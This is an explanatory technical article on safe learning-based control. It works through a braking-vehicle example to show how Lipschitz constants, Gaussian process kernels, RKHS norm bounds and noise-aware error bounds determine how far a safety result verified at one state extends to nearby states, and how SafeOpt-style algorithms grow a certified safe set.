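# When Safety Verified at One State Holds at Nearby States: Correlation, Smoothness and Data in Learned Dynamics Models

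## What does it mean to carry a safety result from one state to another?

A learned dynamics model predicts how a physical system, such as a robot, an aircraft or a car, will move from one moment to the next. Engineers fit the model to recorded data, often building on equations from physics. Before the system goes into use, they want to know from which situations it will behave safely, but they can test or compute the answer for only a limited number of them. They have to infer the rest. For example, if a car stopped in time at one speed, it will presumably also stop in time at a slightly higher speed. Such inferences are common and often correct, but they depend on how smoothly the system's behaviour changes between the tested situation and the untested one, which a single test cannot establish.

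### The system and its model

Control engineers describe a system at one moment by its state, a list of numbers such as position and speed. The state must contain enough information that also knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the next state (Berkenkamp, 2019). An action is something the controller can set, such as brake pressure. A policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state. The dynamics are the function f that turns the current state x and action u into the next state, f(x, u). When the policy chooses the action, the next state is fπ(x) = f(x, π(x)), so the current state alone determines the next one.

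A safety result applies to this whole combination. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) write in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, "Safety is a property of states under a fixed policy". If the engineers change the policy, the old results no longer apply, even though the machine is the same.

Nobody knows f exactly. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, point out that the textbook equations for a robot arm omit contact with its surroundings, rely on imperfect values for the masses and their distribution, and become less accurate as the parts wear. So Berkenkamp and colleagues write the dynamics as the sum of a known part from physics and an unknown error, and learn the error from data. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, compare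 the usual modelling tools by how they represent model error. Linear regression comes with limits on its coefficients. A neural network may come with an error limit that depends on its assumed regularity, and a Gaussian process (explained below) with a probability distribution over the entire dynamics function. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, use a coarser model, which assigns a set of possible next states to each state and action. They call it well-calibrated if the true next state always lies in the set.

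Speed and position vary continuously, so even a narrow range of speeds contains infinitely many states, and a test covers only one of them. Checking every state by computation is also difficult. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe checking their safety condition directly over a continuous domain as intractable without restrictive extra assumptions about the model. They instead check the points of a grid fine enough that every state lies within a chosen distance of a grid point. The number of points grows quickly as the grid gets finer or the state includes more numbers. With a hundred values per number, a two-number state needs ten thousand points and a six-number state needs a trillion. Nearly every state the system visits will still fall between grid points, however fine the grid is.

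### A vehicle with half a metre to spare

A test vehicle drives straight towards a barrier. At a mark on the road, the policy applies the brakes and holds them until the vehicle stops. Engineers run the test once, at a speed v₀, and the vehicle stops 0.5 m short of the barrier. What does this result show about speeds slightly above v₀?

The state here is the vehicle's distance to the barrier and its speed. Every run starts braking at the same mark, so the starting states differ only in speed. A safety margin is a number that is positive when a state meets the safety requirement and measures by how much. Let m(v) be the gap that remains after braking from speed v. If the vehicle needs more road than it has, m(v) is minus the missing length. In the test, m(v₀) was 0.5 m. Conventions vary. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with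 Gaussian Processes*, require a "safety feature" to stay above a threshold, so the margin is the feature minus the threshold. Yang and colleagues reverse the sign and require their constraint function to stay at or below zero.

"This state is safe" can mean three different things, each with its own margin. The margin of a state taken by itself is c(x), which for the vehicle is its current distance to the barrier.

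| Conclusion | Margin | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The state meets the constraint | c(x) | The constraint alone |
| The next step is safe | c(fπ(x)) | The constraint and one step of the dynamics |
| Every later step is safe | The smallest value of c along the run from x | The constraint and the dynamics over the whole run |

The gap between the first row and the last can be large. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car meets the constraint because it has not hit the wall, but to avoid hitting it, the car would have to brake at more than 160 times the acceleration of gravity. The same work therefore reserves the word "safe" for states inside a forward invariant subset of the constraint set, meaning a set of permitted states that the system never leaves once it has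 started there. Yang and colleagues express the same idea by counting the steps from a given state and action to the first violation, in the worst case their model allows. They call the pair feasible only if that number is infinite. Some authors use a stricter condition, the region of attraction, which is a set of starting states from which the system both stays inside the set and eventually settles at its target.

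The margin m(v) in the vehicle example belongs to the last row of the table. The distance to the barrier shrinks as the vehicle brakes, so it is smallest when the vehicle stops. A vehicle that passes the mark far too fast still meets the constraint at that moment and a tenth of a second later.

The three conclusions also differ in how much has to be transferred. When engineers know the constraint, for example because the barrier's position has been surveyed, they can evaluate c at the new state directly and don't need to infer the first conclusion from a neighbouring state. Turchetta and colleagues treat the case of a rover on unmapped terrain, where the constraint is unknown. The other two conclusions depend on the dynamics, which are assumed to be unknown, and over a long run a small difference at the start can grow at every step. Evidence that neighbouring states have similar values of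 c is therefore not enough to conclude that runs starting from them end alike.

### Without an assumption, nothing follows

Suppose the engineers have tested the vehicle at v₀ and at any finite number of other speeds, but not at v₁, which can be as close to v₀ as you like. If we change the true margin function only at v₁, setting it to −3 (an overrun of 3 m) or any other negative value, the new function still agrees with every test. So no finite number of tests can imply that the vehicle stops in time at a speed they did not include.

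Berkenkamp and colleagues call learning a control policy safely "impossible without further assumptions". Their example is a discontinuous system, in which a slight change to the policy can lead to drastically different behaviour. Turchetta and colleagues likewise argue that if the safety feature can jump in value from one state to the next, no method can guarantee that it will visit only safe states. For the vehicle, such a jump might occur if the wheels lock above a certain speed.

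Yang and colleagues try to prove that continuity is necessary. They consider a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs from which the system provably never violates the constraint, and assume it is already as large as the current model permits. They show that the zone can grow only if a revised model rules out some next state for a pair outside it. Since all the data come from inside the zone, those data must provide information about pairs outside it, and they conclude that this is possible only if the dynamics have some form of continuity. The condition for growth is a theorem, but the step to continuity is less rigorous. If the dynamics followed a known formula with one unknown coefficient and a jump at a known speed, a test on one side of the jump would also determine the behaviour on the other, despite the discontinuity. The argument does show that some assumption must relate untested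 states to tested ones. Continuity is the usual choice because it requires little knowledge of the mechanism.

Continuity alone, though, is too weak to be of practical use. If m is continuous and m(v₀) is 0.5 metres, then m stays positive over some range of speeds above v₀, but that range might be 5 km/h wide or a thousandth of that. To find a range that is certain to be safe, engineers need a limit on how fast m can change with speed. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change per unit of distance in its input. A ramp whose steepest part rises 10 cm per metre has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, while a vertical kerb has no finite one. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume such constants for both the dynamics and the policy. If m has Lipschitz constant L, it stays positive at every speed less than 0.5/L above v₀.

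### What correlation between states means

A Lipschitz constant limits the worst case. The other common way to state a smoothness assumption is through probability, where researchers speak of correlation between neighbouring states. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) explains that certifying a state before visiting it requires assuming that knowledge of the constraint at one point also gives information about the region around it.

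The standard tool is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. In the vehicle example, the margin at each speed is a random variable, and a single draw from the process is a complete curve of margin against speed. Data narrow the distribution, which can be pictured as drawing curves at random and discarding those that disagree with the observations (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, chapter *Regression*).

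A mean function and a kernel fix the process. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance of the unknown function's values at two states x and x′, and the correlation is the same quantity on a scale from −1 to 1:

ρ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) / √( k(x, x) · k(x′, x′) )

This covariance measures how the margins at two states vary together across possible vehicles. Suppose a thousand vehicles differ in tyres, brake pads and load in all the ways the engineers consider plausible, so each has its own margin curve. If the vehicles with above-average margins at one speed nearly always have above-average margins at a second speed, by a proportionate amount, the correlation between those two states is close to 1, and a test at one is informative about the other.

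So the correlation is across candidate dynamics, not over time. Gaussian processes over time are common elsewhere, but *Regression* notes that here the process is indexed by the possible inputs. The correlation also does not measure how often two states occur together in the data. A vehicle may pass from dry asphalt to ice within a tenth of a second, so that the two states are adjacent in every log, but engineers can still infer little about its grip on ice from its grip on asphalt. Initial speeds of 50 and 51 km/h never begin the same run, yet most people would expect the two stopping margins to rise and fall together from vehicle to vehicle.

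Under the squared exponential, the most widely used kernel, the correlation depends only on the distance r between two states and equals exp(−r²/2ℓ²). The length scale ℓ is roughly the distance one has to move before the function's value can change significantly. With a length scale of 10 km/h, the margins at 50 and 51 km/h have a correlation of 0.995. The correlation falls to 0.61 between 50 and 60 km/h and to 0.14 between 50 and 70 km/h.

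Those figures are calculated from the formula and the chosen length scale, not measured on a vehicle. Rasmussen and Williams describe the kernel as encoding the modeller's assumptions about the function. The squared exponential kernel makes the strong assumption that the function has derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams report the statistician Michael Stein's objection that this is unrealistic for many physical processes.

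A function's values at two states can be highly correlated even when the states are far apart or the values differ greatly. For example, a straight line with a random intercept and a random slope, each with variance 1, has the kernel 1 + x·x′. The correlation between its values at 10 and at 20 is 0.999, so knowing one value almost determines the other, yet the value at 20 is typically twice as large. To determine how much the values can differ, we need the unscaled kernel, which includes the variance at each state.

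### Many possible vehicles, or this one

A probability over a thousand imagined vehicles is an awkward basis for a promise about the one on the test track. Suppose that every vehicle loses grip abruptly at some threshold speed, and that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 km/h. Only one vehicle in a hundred loses grip between 50 and 51 km/h, so the correlation between "has grip at 50" and "has grip at 51" is 0.98, even though every vehicle has a jump at some speed. More generally, Rasmussen and Williams state that a process can be continuous on average, in the mean-square sense, without its individual functions being continuous.

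*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of statement that look alike. The Bayesian kind treats the function as random, so a claim is "99% probable" if it holds for 99%, by weight, of the curves that are plausible under the prior and not excluded by the data. This can be a useful figure about a fleet if the manufacturer's prior describes that real fleet, but for a single prototype it is a degree of belief that is only as good as the prior.

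The frequentist kind treats the function as fixed and unknown. It provides an error bound ν(x) around the model's prediction μ(x), such that with probability at least 1 − δ

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ν(x) for all x at once,

where f now stands for whichever unknown function the engineers are learning. The probability concerns the data. If the engineers could repeat their noisy measurements on the same vehicle many times, the band would fail to contain the true curve in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. As *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) puts the distinction, chance enters only through the way the data arise, for example through measurement noise. With noise-free measurements the probability drops out, and the bound simply holds. Fiedler and colleagues argue that control with safety guarantees needs this second kind, because the controller has to work on the actual system.

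The bound requires engineers to know in advance a ceiling on the function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, a measure of how complex the function is relative to the kernel. The guarantee covers any function within that ceiling, even one chosen by an adversary, as Berkenkamp's thesis remarks, but it is void if the norm exceeds the ceiling. In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues hoped that domain knowledge could supply the number, and left the method to future work. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) still reported no known way to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge, and concluded that algorithms whose safety relies on it cannot at present be guaranteed safe in practice. Meanwhile, many control engineers had resorted to setting the width of the band by hand. That may work well on a given machine, but, as Fiedler and colleagues point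 out, it gives up the guarantee that was the reason for using the bound.

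## How does correlation between two states limit how much they can differ?

Correlation has no units, but engineers care about how much the safety margin changes from one state to the next, which is measured in metres. Converting a correlation into a limit on that change requires the function's variance at each state and an upper bound on its RKHS norm. With these, a high correlation gives a firm limit on the change, though the correlation needed is often higher than people expect.

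### A distance built from the kernel

The kernel distance between two states x and x′ is

d_k(x, x′) = √( k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) )

If the function has the same variance s² at both states, this simplifies to s·√(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. With s = 1 metre, the kernel distance is 14 cm at a correlation of 0.99 and 45 cm at 0.9. The square root makes the distance rise steeply as soon as the correlation drops below 1.

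When two states have different variances, their kernel distance can be large even if their correlation is close to 1. For the random straight line described earlier, with kernel 1 + x·x′, the distance between 10 and 20 is √(101 + 401 − 402) = 10.

If a function is drawn at random from a zero-mean Gaussian process with kernel k, d_k is the root-mean-square difference between its values at x and x′. It is also the most that any fixed function with an RKHS norm of 1 can differ between the two states. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) proves that these two quantities are always equal.

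Strictly, d_k is a semimetric, because it can be zero between two different states. This happens when the kernel ignores a coordinate. If engineers leave tyre temperature out of the kernel, runs at the same speed on cold and warm tyres are at kernel distance zero, and every later calculation treats their margins as equal.

### From distance to difference

Fixing one argument of a kernel k at a state z gives a function k(·, z), which for the usual kernels is a bump centred on z. The kernel's RKHS consists of all weighted sums of these functions and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum with weights αᵢ and centres zᵢ is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i and j. A function that changes abruptly needs large weights of opposite sign on neighbouring bumps, which give it a large norm.

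The space also has an inner product ⟨·, ·⟩ with a convenient property: the inner product of f with the bump at x is the value f(x). The limit on the difference follows in two lines:

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − k(·, x′)‖ = ‖f‖ · d_k(x, x′)

The first line applies the property at both states. The second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product never exceeds the product of the two norms. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes as folklore the result that every function in the RKHS is Lipschitz continuous with respect to the kernel distance, with its norm as a Lipschitz constant. If ‖f‖ is at most B, then f changes by at most B·d_k between the two states. Here f can be the safety margin or one component of the next state.

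Engineers, however, measure the gap between two states in km/h or metres, and Fiedler warns that the conversion can lose a great deal. If the kernel is itself Lipschitz in the ordinary distance, with constant L, that guarantees only

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √( 2L · |x − x′| )

The limit is proportional to the square root of the distance between the states, so halving the distance lowers the limit by only 29%. The permitted slope therefore grows without bound as the states approach each other, so a Lipschitz kernel does not by itself make the functions Lipschitz.

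Whether a bound on a function's norm makes it Lipschitz depends on the kernel's shape at very short distances, which the length scale alone does not determine. The exponential kernel, exp(−r/ℓ), has a sharp peak at r = 0. Its kernel distance d_k is close to √(2r/ℓ) at short range, so a norm bound gives no Lipschitz constant. The squared exponential kernel has a rounded peak. With variance 1, its kernel distance is d_k = √(2(1 − exp(−r²/2ℓ²))), which is at most r/ℓ because 1 − e^(−t) never exceeds t. Functions with norm up to B are therefore Lipschitz with constant B/ℓ.

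### Predicting from one test, and from several

The inequality compares two values of f without predicting either. Gaussian process regression predicts the value at the new state and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. Suppose engineers measure y = f(x₀) without noise and start from a prior mean of zero. The values at x and x₀ have a joint Gaussian distribution, and conditioning on the measurement gives the posterior mean and variance

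μ(x) = y · k(x, x₀) / k(x₀, x₀)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₀)² / k(x₀, x₀)

When the prior variance is 1 everywhere, the predicted mean and variance at the second state are ρy and 1 − ρ², where y is the measurement at the tested state and ρ is the correlation between the two states. As the distance from the tested state grows, ρ falls from 1 toward 0, so the prediction moves from y toward the prior mean of zero and the variance rises from 0 toward 1.

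For n measurements, collected in a vector y, with noise variance λ, the formulas become

μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ y

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(x)

The vector kₙ(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tested state, Kₙ is the matrix of kernel values among the tested states, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the inverse matrix corrects the weights for overlap between tests. Engineers who use a non-zero prior mean, such as a textbook formula, subtract it from the measurements first and then add it back to the prediction.

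The variance formula does not contain y, so for a given kernel, σ depends on where the engineers tested and not on what they found. The σ around a tested state is the same whether the run there ended half a metre short of the barrier or hit it.

For a fixed function, σ also limits the error. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) describes it geometrically, as the shortest RKHS distance from the bump at x to any weighted sum of the bumps at the tested states. The kernel distance to one tested state is what we get by using that state's bump alone, with its weight set to 1. Choosing the best weights can only shorten the distance, so without noise σ never exceeds the kernel distance to the nearest test. Cauchy–Schwarz then leads to the noise-free error bound, which Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*,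 write as

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) · √( ‖f‖² − ‖μ‖² ) ≤ σ(x) · ‖f‖

The function μ has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through the data. Its squared norm is therefore the part of the complexity that the measurements account for, and only the remainder can make the true function differ from μ between tested states. Dropping the subtraction gives the simpler but looser form on the right.

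### How far half a metre reaches

For the vehicle that stopped 0.5 m short of the barrier from speed v₀, we use a squared exponential kernel with a variance of 1 m² and a length scale of 1 km/h, much shorter than the 10 km/h used earlier. We assume a noise-free measurement m = 0.5 and a norm ceiling B = 2.

These choices allow the margin to change by at most 2 m per km/h. A car braking at a constant 8 m/s² needs 0.49 m more road to stop from 51 km/h than from 50 km/h, so the limit is about four times the change given by the braking formula. In a real project, the formula would go into the prior mean, and the kernel would describe only the remainder. We leave the formula out here to keep the algebra short.

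With one test, the prediction at a neighbouring speed is ρm, σ is √(1 − ρ²), and ‖μ‖² is m². The smallest margin the bound permits is therefore

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) · √(B² − m²)

This is positive when ρ²m² > (1 − ρ²)(B² − m²). Multiplying out, the terms in ρ²m² cancel, which leaves

ρ > √( 1 − (m/B)² ) = √( 1 − 0.0625 ) = 0.968

To turn the correlation into a speed, we invert the kernel: r = ℓ·√(−2 ln ρ), or 0.254 km/h.

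The kernel distance gives nearly the same answer with a simpler calculation. The margin can fall by at most B·√(2 − 2ρ), which is less than m when ρ > 1 − ½(m/B)² = 0.969. This holds for states less than 0.252 km/h apart. The Lipschitz constant B/ℓ gives an even simpler bound, which keeps the margin positive up to a distance of mℓ/B = 0.25 km/h.

| Bound | Correlation needed | Certified distance |
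|---|---|---|
| One-point interpolation, with the subtraction | 0.9682 | 0.254 km/h |
| Kernel distance | 0.9688 | 0.252 km/h |
| Lipschitz constant B/ℓ | 0.9692 | 0.250 km/h |
| One-point interpolation, looser form | 0.9701 | 0.246 km/h |

For one test under this kernel, then, it hardly matters which bound the engineers choose. The ratio m/B matters a great deal.

Under this kernel, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a speed difference of 0.46 km/h. At v₁, the speed 0.46 km/h above v₀, the predicted margin is 0.45 m, but the error bound allows anything from −0.39 m to 1.29 m, and a negative margin means a collision. A margin curve that satisfies every assumption can reach the lower limit. For example, the curve 4.50·k(·, v₀) − 4.44·k(·, v₁) has a norm of 2, equals 0.5 at v₀ and equals −0.39 at v₁. A vehicle with this curve passes the test at v₀ but overruns by 39 cm at v₁.

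A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance but leaves 44% of the standard deviation. To certify a neighbour, that remaining fraction of the standard deviation must be smaller than m/B, which is 25% here. A correlation of 0.9 would have been enough only if the vehicle had stopped at least 0.87 metres short or the engineers had justified a norm ceiling below 1.15.

The kernel determines how far apart two states can be while keeping a correlation of 0.968. Under the exponential kernel with the same length scale, the correlation falls to that level at 0.032 km/h, an eighth of the previous distance. Under the Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, a common compromise between the two, it does so at 0.159 km/h. These distances are not strictly comparable, because a norm of 2 means something different under each kernel, but they show that a required correlation means little without a specified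 kernel.

Two tests together can certify a much wider range of speeds than either can alone. Suppose that the vehicle stops 0.5 m short from two speeds 1.2 km/h apart. Used separately, the tests leave 0.69 km/h in the middle uncertified. The formulas for several measurements predict a margin of 0.56 m at the midpoint, with σ = 0.248 and a multiplier of √(4 − 0.34) = 1.91. The margin there is therefore at least 0.09 m, and this lower bound is higher everywhere else between the two tests. A Lipschitz constant alone could not certify the midpoint, because a curve falling at 2 m per km/h from both tests would be well below zero there. The squared exponential kernel also limits how sharply the curve can bend, so a curve within the norm ceiling cannot fall below zero and rise back to 0.5 m between the two tests.

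### What measurement noise costs

With noisy measurements, the frequentist error bound ν(x) introduced earlier is usually a multiple of the posterior standard deviation:

ν(x) = β · σₙ(x)

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* recommends a formula for β that it derives from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) − 2 ln δ )

The ceiling B covers what the function might do between tests, as before. The rest of the formula accounts for noise. R describes the size of the noise, which must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. λ is the noise variance that the engineers entered into the regression. The determinant grows with the number of tests, and it grows faster when they cover different states than when they repeat each other. The failure probability δ enters only through a logarithm,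 so a stricter guarantee raises β only slightly. For the vehicle, reducing δ from 1% to 0.1% raises β from 5.9 to 6.5.

The noise itself reduces the certified distance much more. If the measured 0.5 m has noise with R = 5 cm, and the engineers set λ = R² and δ = 0.001, the distance shrinks from 0.254 to 0.059 km/h.

Part of that loss is avoidable if 5 cm is a hard limit on the measurement error. The true margin at v₀ is then at least 0.45 m, and the noise-free calculation with 0.45 in place of 0.5 certifies 0.228 km/h. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, extend this kind of reasoning to many measurements and to functions with several outputs. When each measurement j has an error of at most wⱼ, their multiplier for a single output is

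β² = B² + Σⱼ wⱼ²/σⱼ² − yᵀ( Kₙ + diag(σⱼ²) )⁻¹ y

The σⱼ are free parameters here, although they serve as noise levels in the formulas for μ and σ. Every positive choice gives a valid bound, and optimising them at each state gives the tightest bound that the assumptions allow. Earlier closed-form bounds are this bound with the σⱼ fixed at particular values, which explains why those bounds were loose.

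The result does not require the errors to be independent or even random. In Lahr and colleagues' example, a quadrotor learns its unmodelled acceleration while wind disturbs the measurements. A gust affects many measurements in a row, whereas the usual probabilistic bounds assume that each new error averages zero regardless of what came before. The wind is stronger horizontally than vertically, and a joint limit on the error that reflects this gave tighter bounds on average than a separate limit for each direction.

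The price of a worst-case treatment is that repetition may not help. A hundred runs at v₀ could all have read 5 cm too high, so their average need not be any more trustworthy than one run. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, consider deterministic bounds overly conservative for this sort of reason and keep the probabilities. They object to something else in the older formula, which multiplies the noise term by σₙ(x). In a region without data σₙ is large, so the formula adds a large allowance for noise in a place where the uncertainty comes from missing tests. They separate the two:

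|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ B · σ̃ₙ(x) + ηₙ(x)

Here σ̃ₙ is σₙ with the contribution of noise removed, and ηₙ bounds how far the noise in the data can shift the prediction at x. Only ηₙ depends on the type of noise. Teutsch and colleagues derive it for sub-Gaussian noise, bounded noise, noise with somewhat heavier tails (such as errors in wind power forecasts), and noise for which only the variance is known. They also cover correlated noise.

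In simulations with up to 1,000 data points and one to three input dimensions, the new bounds gave a smaller total uncertainty than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every scenario, and the advantage increased with the dimension. An older bound by Fiedler and colleagues was up to 7.5% tighter with few data but soon became looser than the new bounds as data were added. Teutsch and colleagues also tested a controller that had to satisfy a safety constraint when part of the dynamics was unknown. Given enough data, the controller found a provably safe action in more test states with their bound than with either alternative.

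The improvement for a single braking test is modest. With the vehicle's numbers, the certified distance rises from 0.059 to about 0.074 km/h, because there is only one noisy measurement and the noise can't be averaged out. When only the variance of the noise is known, the multiplier grows so quickly that Teutsch and colleagues suggest giving up the guarantee that holds for all states at once. The new bounds still require knowing the kernel and B.

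### Treating the function as random

One way to do without B is to assume that f is itself a random draw from the Gaussian process. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, prove that in this case

|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ √β(τ) · σₙ(x) + γ(τ), with β(τ) = 2 ln( M(τ)/δ ),

for all x in a bounded region at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof lays a grid of spacing τ over the region, with M(τ) points. At each grid point the error has a Gaussian distribution with known standard deviation, so a standard tail estimate applies, and the proof divides the failure probability δ among the points. The term γ(τ) covers the gaps between grid points, using Lipschitz constants for f and μₙ and the continuity of σₙ. A finer grid makes γ small, while β grows only logarithmically. If engineers have no Lipschitz constant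 for f, they can compute one from the kernel that holds with high probability.

For the vehicle with its noise-free test, a range of 2 km/h and a grid spacing of a millionth of a km/h give √β = 6.5 and γ = 1 cm. At δ = 0.001 this certifies 0.075 km/h, much less than the 0.254 km/h obtained from B = 2. If the engineers ask about only one speed, chosen in advance, they can read the probability of a positive margin directly from the posterior. That probability is 97% at 0.254 km/h above v₀ and 85% where the correlation is 0.9.

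The 97% and the certificate from B = 2 rest on incompatible assumptions, so the 97% is not a weaker version of the certificate. As Scampicchio and colleagues point out, a draw from a Gaussian process lies outside the RKHS of its own kernel with probability one. The curves that satisfy B = 2, or any other finite bound, therefore have probability zero under the random model, and an engineer who believes that model cannot defend any finite B.

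Lederer and colleagues overstate the advantage of the larger class of functions. For the squared exponential kernel, they contrast the RKHS, which contains only analytic (extremely smooth) functions, with a sample space of all continuous functions. Draws from a Gaussian process with this kernel can come close to any continuous function, but with probability one they have derivatives of every order, so a vehicle whose margin curve has a kink fits neither assumption. The kernel's parameters also matter as much as before, and a follow-up, *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), adds a method for choosing them from prior knowledge.

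### Bounds for neural networks

All these bounds concern the kernel predictor μₙ, but many learned dynamics models are neural networks. Oliveira (2026), in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, proves a bound of the same form for models that depend non-linearly on a finite list of parameters θ:

|g(x, θₙ) − g(x, θ*)| ≤ 2β · σₙ(x)

Here g(·, θₙ) is the trained network and g(·, θ*) is the true function. The network makes the predictions, and the Gaussian process only computes σₙ, which depends on how well the data cover x.

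The proof first treats the network's output at a state as a function of its parameters. A kernel on the parameters then induces a kernel on the states, whose RKHS contains every function the network can represent. Minimising the training loss over this larger space is a convex problem, and its solution lies within β·σₙ of the truth. The trained network lies within β·σₙ of that solution, so it lies within 2β·σₙ of the truth.

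The formula for β replaces B with the RKHS distance between the true function and the network's random starting point. If the kernel on the parameters never exceeds κ², this distance is at most 2κ, whatever the true function is. This supplies the upper bound that engineers could not derive, but it moves the difficulty into the other assumptions.

The network must be able to represent the true function exactly with some setting of its parameters. Training must also reach the minimum of the loss, which gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee. The proof would also work for any network whose loss is no higher than that of the true parameters, but nobody can check this because the true parameters are unknown. The loss must be strongly convex in the network's output, as squared error is, and include a penalty for moving away from the random starting point. This penalty matches ordinary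 weight decay around the starting values only when the kernel on the parameters is linear.

Finally, the kernel used for σₙ must dominate the one that the network induces. Oliveira shows that, for networks with smooth activation functions, a Matérn kernel does this when multiplied by a large enough constant. The proof shows that the constant is finite but doesn't give its value, and a larger constant means a larger σₙ. The experiments search for the highest point of a function on a grid of 41 points and do not test the bound as a safety certificate. A network of the same kind generated that function, so the representability assumption held by construction. To certify a learned braking model this way, engineers would have to establish that assumption for a real vehicle and find a value for the constant.

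## How far can a set of known safe states be extended?

One test with a margin of 0.5 m certified speeds up to 0.25 km/h above the tested one, assuming the margin changes by at most 2 m per km/h. The engineers can now run a second test within that range without risking a collision, and its result may certify higher speeds. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, repeats this step to search for good system settings without ever trying an unsafe one. Most later safe exploration methods start from its expansion rule.

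### Growing a safe set from a seed

Turchetta and colleagues, whose algorithm SafeMDP extends SafeOpt to systems that move from state to state, write the rule as

Sₜ = { x : lₜ(x′) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in Sₜ₋₁ }

Here Sₜ is the safe set after round t, lₜ is a lower bound on the safety feature, d is the distance between two states and h is the threshold. For a safety margin, h is zero. The full procedure runs as follows:

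1. Start from a seed, one or more states already known to be safe.
2. At each safe state, compute a lower and an upper bound on the margin from the Gaussian process posterior and its error bound.
3. Subtract L times the distance to each state outside the set, and admit every state where the result is still at or above the threshold.
4. Look for safe states where a measurement as high as the upper bound would admit at least one new state. Measure at whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds.
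5. Update the posterior and repeat, until no such state remains or all their gaps are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

SafeMDP keeps the tightest bounds found in any round, so a state that has entered the set never leaves it.

Suppose the vehicle's true margin falls by 0.4 m per km/h, but the engineers don't know this. They assume L = 2, measure without noise and always test at the edge of the certified range.

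| Round | Tested speed above v₀ | Margin found | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 km/h | 0.50 m | 0.25 km/h |
| 2 | 0.25 km/h | 0.40 m | 0.45 km/h |
| 3 | 0.45 km/h | 0.32 m | 0.61 km/h |
| 4 | 0.61 km/h | 0.26 m | 0.74 km/h |
| 10 | 1.08 km/h | 0.07 m | 1.12 km/h |

The true boundary is 1.25 km/h above v₀. Each round covers a fifth of the remaining distance, because the true slope is a fifth of the assumed maximum, so the certified range approaches the boundary without reaching it. Covering 90% of the distance takes 11 tests. If the engineers had assumed L = 4 to be cautious, it would have taken 22 tests.

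Noise stops the expansion early. If every lower bound is 5 cm below the true margin, the rule admits no more states once the true margin has shrunk to 5 cm, so the last 0.125 km/h stays uncertified no matter how many rounds follow. Turchetta and colleagues therefore define complete exploration relative to ε. The algorithm must find every state it could reach by knowing the feature to within ε, and it must not admit any state it couldn't reach if it knew the feature exactly. They prove that SafeMDP does both with high probability, provided that L and the upper bound on the RKHS norm are valid.

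A coarse grid also stops the expansion. If the speeds on the grid are 0.1 km/h apart, the rule can admit the next speed only from a speed with a margin of at least 0.2 m. The vehicle's certified range would then end at 0.8 km/h, almost half a km/h short of the boundary, even with perfect measurements.

### Expanding with the posterior alone

SafeOpt uses the Gaussian process only at states already in the safe set, and relies on the Lipschitz constant L to judge states outside it. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) drop L, which they consider difficult to tune. Their safe set contains the seed and every state where the posterior's lower bound, μ(x) − β·σ(x), is at least the threshold.

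This makes little difference after one test, as the previous section showed, but more after two. With margins of 0.5 m at v₀ and 0.4 m at 0.25 km/h above it, the lower bound from the squared exponential kernel with a norm ceiling of 2 stays positive up to 0.58 km/h above v₀, while the Lipschitz rule stops at 0.45 km/h. The Lipschitz rule allows for the possibility that the margin could fall at the maximum rate from the second test onward, whereas the posterior also reflects how slowly the margin fell between the two tests.

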